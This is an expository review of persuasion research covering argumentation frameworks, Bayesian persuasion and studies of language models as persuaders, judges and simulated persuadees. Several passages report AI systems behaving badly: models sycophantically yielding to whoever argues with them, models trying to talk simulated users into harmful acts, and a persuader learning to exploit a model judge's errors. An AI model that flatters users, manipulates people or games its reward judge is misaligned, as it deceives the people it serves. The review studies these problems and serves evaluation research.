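People's confidence in an argument changes less sharply than the grounded extension implies. *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* (Hunter, 2016) describes an experiment by Rahwan and colleagues on chains like the one about Mill Road. When B attacked A, people's confidence in A did not necessarily fall to zero, and when C attacked B, it did not necessarily recover in full. The paper also describes an experiment by Cerutti and colleagues in which a more detailed logical model matched most people's conclusions, but participants' prior knowledge of the subject sometimes changed the result. For example, a councillor who thinks speed cameras rarely work may reject C without saying so, and the graph would then lack an arrow for that objection.

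Someone also has to draw the graph, and programs that extract arguments from text often miss the links between them. A single missed link can reverse the result. Without the arrow from C to B, the grounded extension would be {B, C}, and the case for protecting children would fail.

### Attacks that depend on the audience's values

Suppose one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because enterprise should be rewarded. Bench-Capon points out in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that neither is likely to back down. Each may accept that the other has a good argument but think it promotes a less important value. Bench-Capon credits this idea to Perelman and builds it into Dung's graphs. Each argument promotes one value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

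Bench-Capon applies this to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic who is out, and uses some of hers to save his life. Must he compensate her, even if he is too poor to pay? Four arguments form a circle:

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | People may use someone else's property to save their own life. | Life | d |
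| b | Anyone who infringes another person's property rights must pay compensation. | Property | a |
| c | Nobody should die because they are poor. | Life | b |
| d | Even starvation is no defence against theft. | Property | c |

Every argument has an attacker, so Dung's grounded extension is empty. But an audience that puts life above property disregards b's attack on a and d's attack on c. It accepts a and c, which defeat the other two, and concludes that Hal owes nothing if he cannot pay. An audience that puts property above life disregards the attacks by a and c. It accepts b and d, and concludes that Hal did wrong if he cannot pay. The two audiences reach different conclusions from the same graph, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

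Adding arguments can lead the audiences to agree. Bench-Capon adds the arguments that Hal put Carla's life at risk by using insulin she might need, and that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. Both arguments promote life, so they can defeat a and c even for an audience that puts life first. Once c is defeated, b has no remaining attacker, and both audiences conclude that Hal must replace what he took.

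This suggests that another argument about safety would fail to persuade a shopkeeper who ranks trade above safety. The resident could succeed by arguing that slower streets attract more customers, because that argument promotes trade, the shopkeeper's highest value.

A fair test requires measuring the audience's ranking of values beforehand, as it does for Perelman's account. The ranking is also absolute, so an attack based on a lower-ranked value fails however much is at stake. If an audience puts safety above trade, the argument for a rule that prevents one minor injury a year would survive the objection that the rule would close every shop on the road. Most people probably trade values off against each other, so a large loss of one can outweigh a small gain in another.

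The framework also cannot represent doubt. Bench-Capon lets factual arguments defeat arguments of any value, but the shopkeeper may not believe that slower streets attract customers. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) also criticises value-based frameworks because they cannot represent beliefs and because nobody had evaluated them in experiments.

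### Arguments as evidence

Bayesian models represent doubt as a probability. For Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, the strength of an argument depends on its content and not just its form. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability a person gives to the claim being true, divided by the probability they give to it being false, before they encounter the argument. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

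Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a lower limit would reduce injuries on Mill Road. The resident reports that injuries fell in a nearby town after it lowered its limits. The councillor gives such a fall a probability of 0.6 if lower limits work and 0.1 if they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 6.

prior odds = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

posterior odds = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

posterior probability = 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.6

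The same evidence should move other councillors by different amounts. One who starts at 0.8 should end at 0.96, a rise of only 0.16, and one who starts at 0.01 should end at about 0.06. A small change of opinion therefore does not always mean that the listener was biased or the argument was poor.

The model also distinguishes undercutting from rebutting attacks, which Dung's graphs represent in the same way. According to *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models*, an undercutting attack returns the probability of the conclusion to its prior value. For example, the shopkeeper may point out that the town rebuilt its most dangerous junction in the same month. If that fully explains the fall in injuries, the first councillor's probability should return from 0.6 to 0.2. A rebutting attack, such as a study that found no benefit from lower limits on similar roads, would push the probability below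 0.2.

### Appeals to ignorance and authority

Textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, as in "Nobody has shown that lower limits delay ambulances, so they do not." But people reasonably accept arguments of the same form, such as concluding that a drug is safe because careful trials found no harm. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, conclude that it must be the content of the bad examples that makes them bad.

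In the ambulance case, the argument's strength depends on how hard anyone has looked for delays. Suppose a councillor starts with a 0.5 probability that lower limits cause no delay.

| | A careful study found no delay | Nobody has studied the question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no reported delay, if there is none | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Probability of no reported delay, if there is one | 0.10 | 0.95 |
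| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.05 |
| Probability of no delay, after the argument | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The argument from ignorance is strong in the first case and almost worthless in the second.

The Bayesian view treats appeals to authority the same way, since the source of an argument is often evidence. The traditional view, as *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes it, is that arguments should be judged on their content and that relying on the source is fallacious. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach captures important aspects of a source's reliability that traditional approaches do not address.

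If a surgeon has a 0.9 probability of endorsing lower limits when they work and 0.15 when they don't, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as the figures from the nearby town. If the surgeon endorses every road safety measure regardless of the evidence, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement should not change anyone's belief. In the elaboration likelihood model, by contrast, an endorsement can sway people who are not weighing evidence.

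A listener can revise their opinion of the source as well as of the claim. Suppose the councillor, who again starts at 0.2, thinks the surgeon is equally likely to know the answer or to be guessing, and that a guess is equally likely to go either way. The surgeon says that lower limits work. The probability of hearing this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from an informed surgeon and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from a guessing one. The councillor should now put the probability that the surgeon is informed at 0.10 / 0.35, or 0.29, down from 0.5. But the probability that lower limits work rises to (0.10 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.35, or 0.43. The surgeon has partly persuaded the councillor while losing credibility. If the councillor had already thought the claim likely, the surgeon would have gained credibility, which may be part of why strong arguments raised students' opinion of the source in Petty and colleagues' experiment.

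Somebody has to supply the probabilities for all these results, and few councillors could say how likely injuries would be to fall if lower limits did not work. Here too, a fair test requires asking people for their probabilities before they hear the argument. Real listeners may also not follow the rule, for example if they scrutinise only unwelcome evidence.

Finally, the rule applies most naturally to factual claims. The councillor can use it to estimate how likely a lower limit is to prevent injuries, but whether the council should lower the limit also depends on how much delay to drivers is acceptable.

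### Automated persuasion systems

Hunter's more practical aim is an automated persuasion system, a program that tries to change what someone believes or does by exchanging arguments with them. The system has a protocol that sets out the moves each side may make, a model of the persuadee, and a strategy for choosing the next argument.

In Hunter's example, the system suggests an exercise class. The user objects that classes are boring, so the system suggests indoor climbing, which the user thinks is too expensive. The system asks whether the user has a job. The user answers no, and the system replies that the local sports centre offers free climbing to people registered as unemployed. The user agrees to try it. The user picks each objection from a menu rather than typing freely, so the system does not need to understand language.

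The model of the persuadee helps the system choose between replies. Two smokers may both be reluctant to quit, one because they expect to eat more and gain weight, and the other because they expect to become anxious and lose too much weight. The system could suggest a healthy eating course to the first and a yoga class to the second.

The system can represent such differences by assigning each argument a probability that the persuadee believes it. If argument B attacks argument A and nothing attacks B, Dung's framework accepts only B. The probabilities can instead represent a persuadee who believes A and thinks B is nonsense.

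Hadoux and colleagues also model the persuadee's concerns, the things that matter to that person. A passer-by may believe that a hospital charity funds cancer research and that it buys hearing equipment for deaf people. If the passer-by is probably a professor, and so likely to care more about research, a fundraiser with time for one argument would do better to mention the research.

A system should also consider that people lose patience. Suppose argument X would persuade 60 percent of those who hear it out but takes three exchanges, while Y would persuade 50 percent and takes one. If one person in ten leaves during each exchange, the expected success rates are

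X: 0.9³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44

Y: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The system should choose Y, although X is more persuasive to anyone who stays. Hunter recommends weighing the two this way, and argues more generally that a persuader should select a few effective arguments rather than present every possible one.

### A trial on university fees

Hadoux and colleagues built a system to argue about the £9,000 annual fee that British universities charged students. They wrote 146 arguments and arranged them in two graphs, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them. The system always took the side the participant opposed. Participants could choose several listed counterarguments at once, or say that none applied to them.

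To fill in the model, the researchers recruited 80 people for each of 13 groups of arguments to rate how much they believed each argument. At least 40 more per group labelled the concerns that each argument touched on, such as student finances or fairness, and another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance. A program then learned to predict a new participant's ranking from their personality and background. In total, modelling this single topic took about 1,700 people.

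The system predicts how belief in an argument changes as the discussion goes on. In a worked example that Hadoux and colleagues give, A, B and C start with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. If B attacks A and C attacks B, as on Mill Road, each attack first lowers belief in its target:

attacked belief = initial belief × (1 − initial belief in the attacker)

This takes A from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and B from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Some of the belief then returns, depending on how well the attacker has held up:

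final belief = attacked belief + (1 − final belief in the attacker) × (1 − attacked belief)

B ends at 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82 ≈ 0.43, and A at 0.32 + 0.57 × 0.68 ≈ 0.71. The attack weakens A, and the defence restores most but not all of the loss, much as Rahwan and colleagues had observed in people.

However, the example does not quite follow the researchers' definition, which restores belief only when every attacker ends at 0.5 or below. C ends at 0.7, so B should stay at 0.18. A would then rise to 0.88, higher than before any attack, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended.

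The system scored a possible dialogue by multiplying the participant's predicted final belief in the main claim by how well the arguments matched the participant's likely concerns, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It couldn't score every possible dialogue because there were too many, so before each move it simulated 1,000 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and chose the move that led to the best results. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is also part of the Go program AlphaGo.

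In the trial, participants rated their view of the fees on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after talking to either this tailored system or one that chose its counterarguments at random.

| | Tailored system | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Mean change towards the system's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the system's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
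| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |

The change was statistically significant for the tailored system but not for the random one, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring helped. This doesn't follow, because two almost identical results can differ in significance. Testing the effect of tailoring requires comparing the systems directly, and they differed by only 0.023 points on a six-point range. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an experiment would need about 7,400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The trial also had no control group without a discussion.

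Hadoux and colleagues summarise an earlier study with more encouraging results. In that study of 100 participants, a system that chose arguments based only on the persuadee's concerns was more persuasive than one that chose them at random.

The trial does provide good evidence against using Dung's framework to predict persuasion. In 104 of the 126 dialogues with the tailored system, the system answered every objection the participant raised. All of these would count as wins in Dung's framework, but 37.5 percent of those participants moved away from the system's side. In 15 percent of all the tailored system's dialogues, participants disagreed with an argument but found none of the listed objections applicable, so even 146 arguments did not cover every objection people had.

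### Choosing what the other person learns

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how much a persuader can influence a perfectly rational person without lying. In their model, called Bayesian persuasion, the persuader (the sender) decides what information the other person (the receiver) will get, and the receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In the best-known example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

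The judge never convicts without an investigation, and convicts only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Result incriminates | Result clears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

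Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60 percent of all defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor cannot do any better than this. The receiver's beliefs after each possible result, weighted by how often the result occurs, must average out to the prior belief:

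0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, and beliefs across all cases must average to the prior of 0.3, so at most 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent, of cases can end in conviction. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's general solution, the sender likewise chooses the distribution of beliefs with the highest expected payoff among those whose average equals the prior.

The judge's average belief in guilt is 0.3 with or without an investigation. An experiment that measured only average belief would find no persuasive effect, even though the investigation raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent. Results that depend on a threshold, such as a verdict or a vote, can change greatly while average belief stays the same.

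The model depends on the judge knowing how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, and on the prosecutor being unable to change the rules after seeing the results. The resident, however, can read ten studies and quote only the one that supports a lower limit, and a councillor who suspects this should discount the evidence. The investigation also has only two possible results, while the resident can word a letter in countless ways. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) argues that the classic methods of solving the model fail when messages are in natural language.

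### Language models as senders and receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base a test on Bayesian persuasion in which one language model (the sender) tries to persuade another (the receiver). They took 475 claims from four collections, including ChangeMyView and the Anthropic data. The receiver, usually the small model Llama 3.1 8B, rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7 before and after the sender tried to persuade it.

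The strongest of the seven senders Cheng and You compared, DeepSeek-R1, raised the rating by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62. They also used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, with the rise in the receiver's rating as the reward. Training increased the smaller model's average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also made the model more persuasive to Mistral 7B, a receiver it had not trained against, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting one model's weaknesses.

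The choice of receiver mattered more than most differences between senders. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A score on this test therefore partly measures how easily the receiver is persuaded.

The receivers probably also differ from the rational judge in the theory. The judge knows the rule that produced the report, while the language models are given only the sender's messages. And if a receiver's prior beliefs are accurate and its ratings move in step with its beliefs, persuasion should barely change its average rating, because the gains and losses in belief cancel out. The average rose by 1.27 points, so at least one of these conditions probably does not hold. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational, but cite evidence that they come close to Bayesian reasoning in many settings.

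The theory predicts that the gains from persuasion are largest when the receiver starts out undecided, since someone firmly opposed is hard to move and someone already in favour can't be moved much further. Cheng and You report that their results closely match this prediction, but they found the larger gains at medium to high levels of prior confidence, so the match is only partial.

Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama, to check whether the receivers behaved plausibly. They judged that Llama usually changed its view in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Because they were rating Llama's changes of view rather than reporting their own, the check does not establish that the same messages would persuade people.

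## Language models as judges of persuasiveness

Testing one campaign advertisement on voters takes about 800 people. A language model can read thousands of arguments at little cost, so researchers increasingly use models instead of people to score persuasiveness. They ask a model to choose the more convincing of two arguments, rate how persuasive a text is, predict whether a particular person will change their mind, or play the person being persuaded. Bozdag and colleagues warn that these roles can interfere with one another, because a model that is easy to persuade may be swayed by the text it is supposed to assess.

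### Early tests on debates

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested how well four models could predict votes on political debates from debate.org. Voters could answer each question with for, against or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4 picked the side that most voters thought had argued better 60.5 percent of the time. Individual voters agreed with the majority 60.7 percent of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as an individual voter. Llama 2 matched the majority only 25 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

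The researchers also gave the models demographic details about individual voters and asked which side each voter agreed with. On 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 correctly predicted 42.8 percent of views before the debate and 44.4 percent of views afterwards, when it could also read the debate. Crowd workers scored about 40 percent on both tasks. These results don't show that GPT-4 can tell which arguments will change a voter's mind, because many voters presumably kept the view they started with and the difference between GPT-4's two scores is within the margin of error.

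Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, tested predictions of change more directly. They showed two Llama models part of a ChangeMyView discussion and asked how likely the poster was to award a delta. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25. The models scored 0.282 and 0.312, which improved to 0.236 and 0.238 after the researchers rescaled the forecasts using a small amount of data. But forecasting the average delta rate for every discussion would have scored about 0.231.

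Models do better at predicting what readers find convincing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of annotators on 72 percent of pairs of arguments. On average, 65 percent of annotators sided with the majority, so the model matched the majority view slightly more often than a typical annotator did. Any two annotators agreed with each other on only 56 percent of pairs, but this is a less fair comparison because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's.

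### Eight models in the poster's place

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared eight language models with the posters on ChangeMyView. They collected replies that had won a delta without further discussion and paired each with a randomly chosen failed reply to the same post, which gave them 3,016 pairs. They told each model that it had written the original post, showed it one reply at a time, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

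They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the measure that the IBM researchers had used for their annotators, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Half of the replies had won a delta, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 however many replies a model accepts. For a model that accepts 80 percent of them, for example, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Kappa then simplifies to

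κ = 2 × accuracy − 1

Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models were right between 54 and 59 percent of the time. Kappa can be much higher when people agree on what a good answer is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people on a different judging task, and the best models matched it.

The eight models had similar error rates but made different kinds of errors. The table shows the most extreme model in each direction and the most balanced one.

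| Model | Accepted a failed reply | Rejected a successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.6% of judgments | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 13.4% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models also accepted too many replies, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen2.5 rejected too many. MiniMax-M2.5 looks balanced, but it gave the same answer across three runs only 58.5 percent of the time.

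"Too many" is relative to this sample, in which half the replies had succeeded. Far fewer succeed on the forum itself, and the prompt did not mention the sample's proportion. A model that rejects most replies could therefore have a realistic estimate of how often posters change their minds.

### What sways posters and what sways models

Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to find which features were associated with acceptance by posters and by models. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of a feature were more likely to be accepted, when the other features were equal.

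| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Few words in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

(An asterisk marks a ratio that is not significantly different from 1.)

Posters and models both favoured long replies with links. But posters were more often persuaded by replies that shared few words with their post, while models favoured replies that reused its wording. On Mill Road, the resident who made the new point that pedestrians spend more might be more likely to persuade the shopkeeper, though a model might favour the resident who answered in the shopkeeper's own words.

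The result for posters also strengthens Tan and colleagues' finding about overlap, because Chen and colleagues paired replies at random and not by similarity.

Chen and colleagues also report that models rejected replies to longer posts much more often than people did, and accepted replies more often when the post used "I" a lot. These comparisons are less informative because every post in the sample has as many successful replies as failed ones. No feature of the post can therefore predict the posters' verdicts on its own, whereas the models could accept both replies to a post, or neither.

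To study emotional appeals, the researchers had GPT-5.1 label each reply as using logos, pathos, ethos or a combination. Replies that used only pathos persuaded posters 42 percent of the time and models 24 percent of the time on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the figure for posters could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 54 percent. Models probably give emotional appeals too little weight, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

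Models also accepted replies that combined ethos with other appeals more often than posters did. When a reply combined all three appeals, models accepted it 66 percent of the time and posters 57 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give credibility too much weight. But the comparison does not control for length, and a reply with three kinds of appeal is probably longer than most. Whether a post was about a fact, a value or a policy made no clear difference to how well models and posters agreed.

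### Playing the poster or observing

In a second version of the experiment, the models acted as outside observers instead of playing the poster, and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight accepted fewer replies than before and now rejected too many.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts changed most between roles. It accepted about 80 percent of replies as the poster and 20 percent as an observer, and its two verdicts on the same reply matched only 41 percent of the time. Its agreement with the real posters was poor in both roles (kappa of about 0.09 as the poster and 0.06 as an observer). GLM-4.7, which already rejected most replies, gave the same verdict in both roles 90 percent of the time.

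Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in to whoever is arguing with it. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. People tend to show the opposite pattern, expecting messages to influence others more than themselves.

As observers, the models also relied on most features of the text more as the posters did. The effect of the post's length shrank the most. But the change of role did not affect all replies equally, since acceptance fell by about 24 to 26 points for replies that used logos and by only 14 to 20 points for the others. Researchers who report how persuadable a model is should therefore also report which role it played.

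### Whether other people would do better

One poster's delta is a noisy standard. Freeborn and colleagues call it idiosyncratic and point out that it probably misses smaller changes of view. Some of the failed replies in Chen and colleagues' sample may have started exchanges that later won a delta. The prompt also told the models to require at least a substantial change of view, while posters sometimes award a delta for a corrected detail.

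This noise limits how accurately any judge can predict deltas. Suppose half of all replies have a 70 percent chance of winning a delta and the other half have a 30 percent chance. Two judges who could tell these groups apart perfectly would always agree with each other, but would agree with the posters only 70 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.4.

Chen and colleagues also found that any two models agreed more with each other (kappa from 0.19 to 0.55) than any model did with the posters. They take this as a sign that models share a way of judging that people do not, but two careful human readers might also agree more with each other than with the posters.

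Hidey and McKeown made the best available comparison with people. They asked crowd workers whether the poster would find each of two replies convincing. One of the two had won a delta, so chance agreement is again 50 percent. The majority verdict of three workers was right 57 percent of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.14, which is in the middle of the range for the eight models. The comparison is rough, because the workers judged only 200 discussions and could read everything each challenger had written. But it provides no evidence that bystanders predict deltas better than language models do.

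Noise is not the whole explanation, though. On the same discussions, Hidey and McKeown's neural network, trained on thousands of deltas, was right 63 percent of the time, so the text contained clues that the workers had missed. Random noise in the deltas would weaken the link between new content and success among posters, but it would not explain why models tend to choose replies that stay close to the post. Bystanders may also favour such replies, and researchers could test this by having people judge the same 3,016 pairs.

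### Models as legal decision-makers

A judge in court should be open to persuasion by both sides, but should not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models behave in this role, using 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judges (models with various settings for how much they reason) read one argument from each side before deciding a case.

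Every advocate argued both sides of the cases, so each should have won about half the time if advocate quality made no difference. The more successful advocate in a pairing won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge.

The number of separate points in an argument had a small effect, with more points helping with some judges and hurting with others. The side that made more points won 59 percent of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B was the judge, but only 43 percent of the time with one version of Gemini 3 Pro. The difference was significant for eight of the 20 judges, three of which favoured fewer points. The point counts are uncertain because what qualifies as a separate point is a matter of opinion. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 arguments, and a language model then counted the points in the full set.

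Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did best, and those that relied mainly on its purpose did worst, with odds of winning about 35 percent lower. Suttle and Lillis caution that the type of argument may not have caused the difference, since an advocate may appeal to a law's purpose because its wording favours the other side.

Swapping the order of the two sides, which should not matter, changed the verdict in 11 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the judge. The rate was highest for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had seemed the hardest judge to persuade, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

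Suttle and Lillis checked this by having each model decide the cases without any arguments, then showing it an argument for the side it had rejected. This time GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 82 percent of cases, while one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7 percent. The set-up mattered here too. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 percent of cases when it saw only the argument, and in 55 percent when the conversation also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy as well.

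They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116. Like the model judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last. Because the graduates agreed so little, it is hard to say whether the models were wrong about GPT-4o.

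### Models that play the persuadee

Some tests replace the whole audience with a model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. These tests are cheap and raise fewer ethical problems than experiments on people, but their results apply to people only if the target model's responses shift for the same reasons as people's views do, and by similar amounts.

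Researchers do not always check whether a simulated persuadee is as easy to persuade as a person. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) uses a simulated persuadee in conversations about donating to charity. To test it, three annotators tried to tell simulated users from real ones. They labelled 48 percent of the conversations human and 32 percent simulated, and could not decide on the rest. A simulated persuadee can sound human in such a test and still donate far more readily than a person would.

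The Attempt to Persuade Eval avoids much of this problem because it measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, designed it to test whether models will argue for harmful acts. The model under test talks to GPT-4o, which plays a user who hardly believes the statement being discussed. GPT-4o also serves as the evaluator, labelling each of the tested model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to mass murder and torture.

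On the 100 most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user 59 times, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts. In a later round of tests, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

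The evaluator's labels are fairly reliable. They matched the majority verdict of three researchers 84 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.66) on a sample that excluded plain refusals, which are easy to label, and included many hard cases. When Kowal and colleagues used five different models as the evaluator, the share of GPT-4o's first messages on the most harmful topics that counted as attempts varied only from 56 to 65 percent. Replacing the simulated user with Gemini 2.5 Pro widened the range to 57–74 percent, so the choice of simulated user has some influence.

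The evaluator was much worse at judging how persuasive a message was meant to be. Kowal and colleagues told models to write with a given degree of persuasiveness and asked the evaluator to identify the degree. With GPT-4o as the writer, accuracy fell from 86 percent on the coarsest scale to 2 percent on a scale with 100 steps. On the 100-step scale, the evaluator chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. The test is harsh, because a guess of 62 counts as wrong when the answer is 63, and the writer may have missed the intended degree. Still, the results are a reason to distrust any fine-grained persuasiveness score from a model.

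### Which uses the evidence supports

Language models are most reliable at labelling what a message does, such as whether it is an attempt to persuade. People largely agree on these labels, so researchers can check the model's labels against theirs. For the same reason, a model can usefully play the person being persuaded when it only has to keep the conversation going, particularly on topics where an experiment on real people would be unethical.

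Models can also give a rough idea of which of two arguments most readers would call more convincing, especially when one is clearly better. Showing a model each pair in both orders would reveal verdicts that depend on position. In the tests of the Persuasion Index, GPT-4o was much less accurate on deltas than on the UKPConvArg1 ratings, which suggests that such verdicts are not reliable predictions of who will change their mind.

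The evidence does not support using an off-the-shelf model to predict whether a particular person will be persuaded, or to estimate a persuasive effect in percentage points. Bystanders may be no better than models at predicting whether someone will be persuaded, and neither can replace asking that person.

Using a language model's judgements to train a persuader is even riskier, because the persuader would learn to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge favours replies that stay close to the original post, the persuader will probably learn to repeat people's own words back to them. A reward model trained on real changes in people's attitudes is safer, but it requires the large experiments that a model judge was supposed to replace.

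## What makes language models persuasive

Training a reward model on real changes in attitude takes tens of thousands of conversations with people. Hackenburg and colleagues collected that many for their 2025 *Science* study, which found only a small benefit from personalization. They also varied the models' size, training and instructions, so researchers can use their data to compare several possible reasons why a language model persuades.

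### How the experiments worked

Three online experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 had 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so there were about 42,000 individuals. Participants rated statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the statements again, as did a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

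The researchers randomly assigned the model, any extra persuasion training, the strategy it had to use and its access to personal data. They could therefore compare two models or two strategies using results from many combinations of model and strategy.

Between 2 and 4 percent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, slightly more in some conditions than in others. The main results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion. The participants were not a representative sample of the UK, but weighting them by age, sex and education also made little difference to the results.

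### A conversation or a single message

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of chatting with it. Messages from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and conversations with it had an effect 2.94 points larger. For GPT-4.5, messages had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of conversations was 3.60 points larger. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is about 48 percent of 6.1.

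Recent smaller experiments had reportedly produced different results, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages when other factors were equal. It also found that models based on GPT-4 were more persuasive than Claude 3 models, and that effects were larger on health than on politics. These are comparisons between studies, which may also have differed in ways the analysis did not cover.

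It is less clear why conversation works better. A model that chats with the shopkeeper on Mill Road can answer the point about ambulances as soon as the shopkeeper raises it. But seven turns can also contain far more than 200 words, and nine minutes gives people a long time to think about one issue. Researchers could separate these explanations by having some participants read the transcript of someone else's conversation. Those participants would see just as much text, but the model would not be responding to their objections.

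### Larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its general training. To isolate the effect of size, they took open models, whose weights are public, and gave them all the same further training in ordinary conversation. For these models, the effect in the first experiment roughly followed the formula

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

where C is the amount of computation in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, has a C of 36,450, so the formula predicts an effect of 8.8 points. The measured effect was 8.7. For the smallest, with a C of 7.2, the formula predicts 2.0 points and the measured effect was 1.2.

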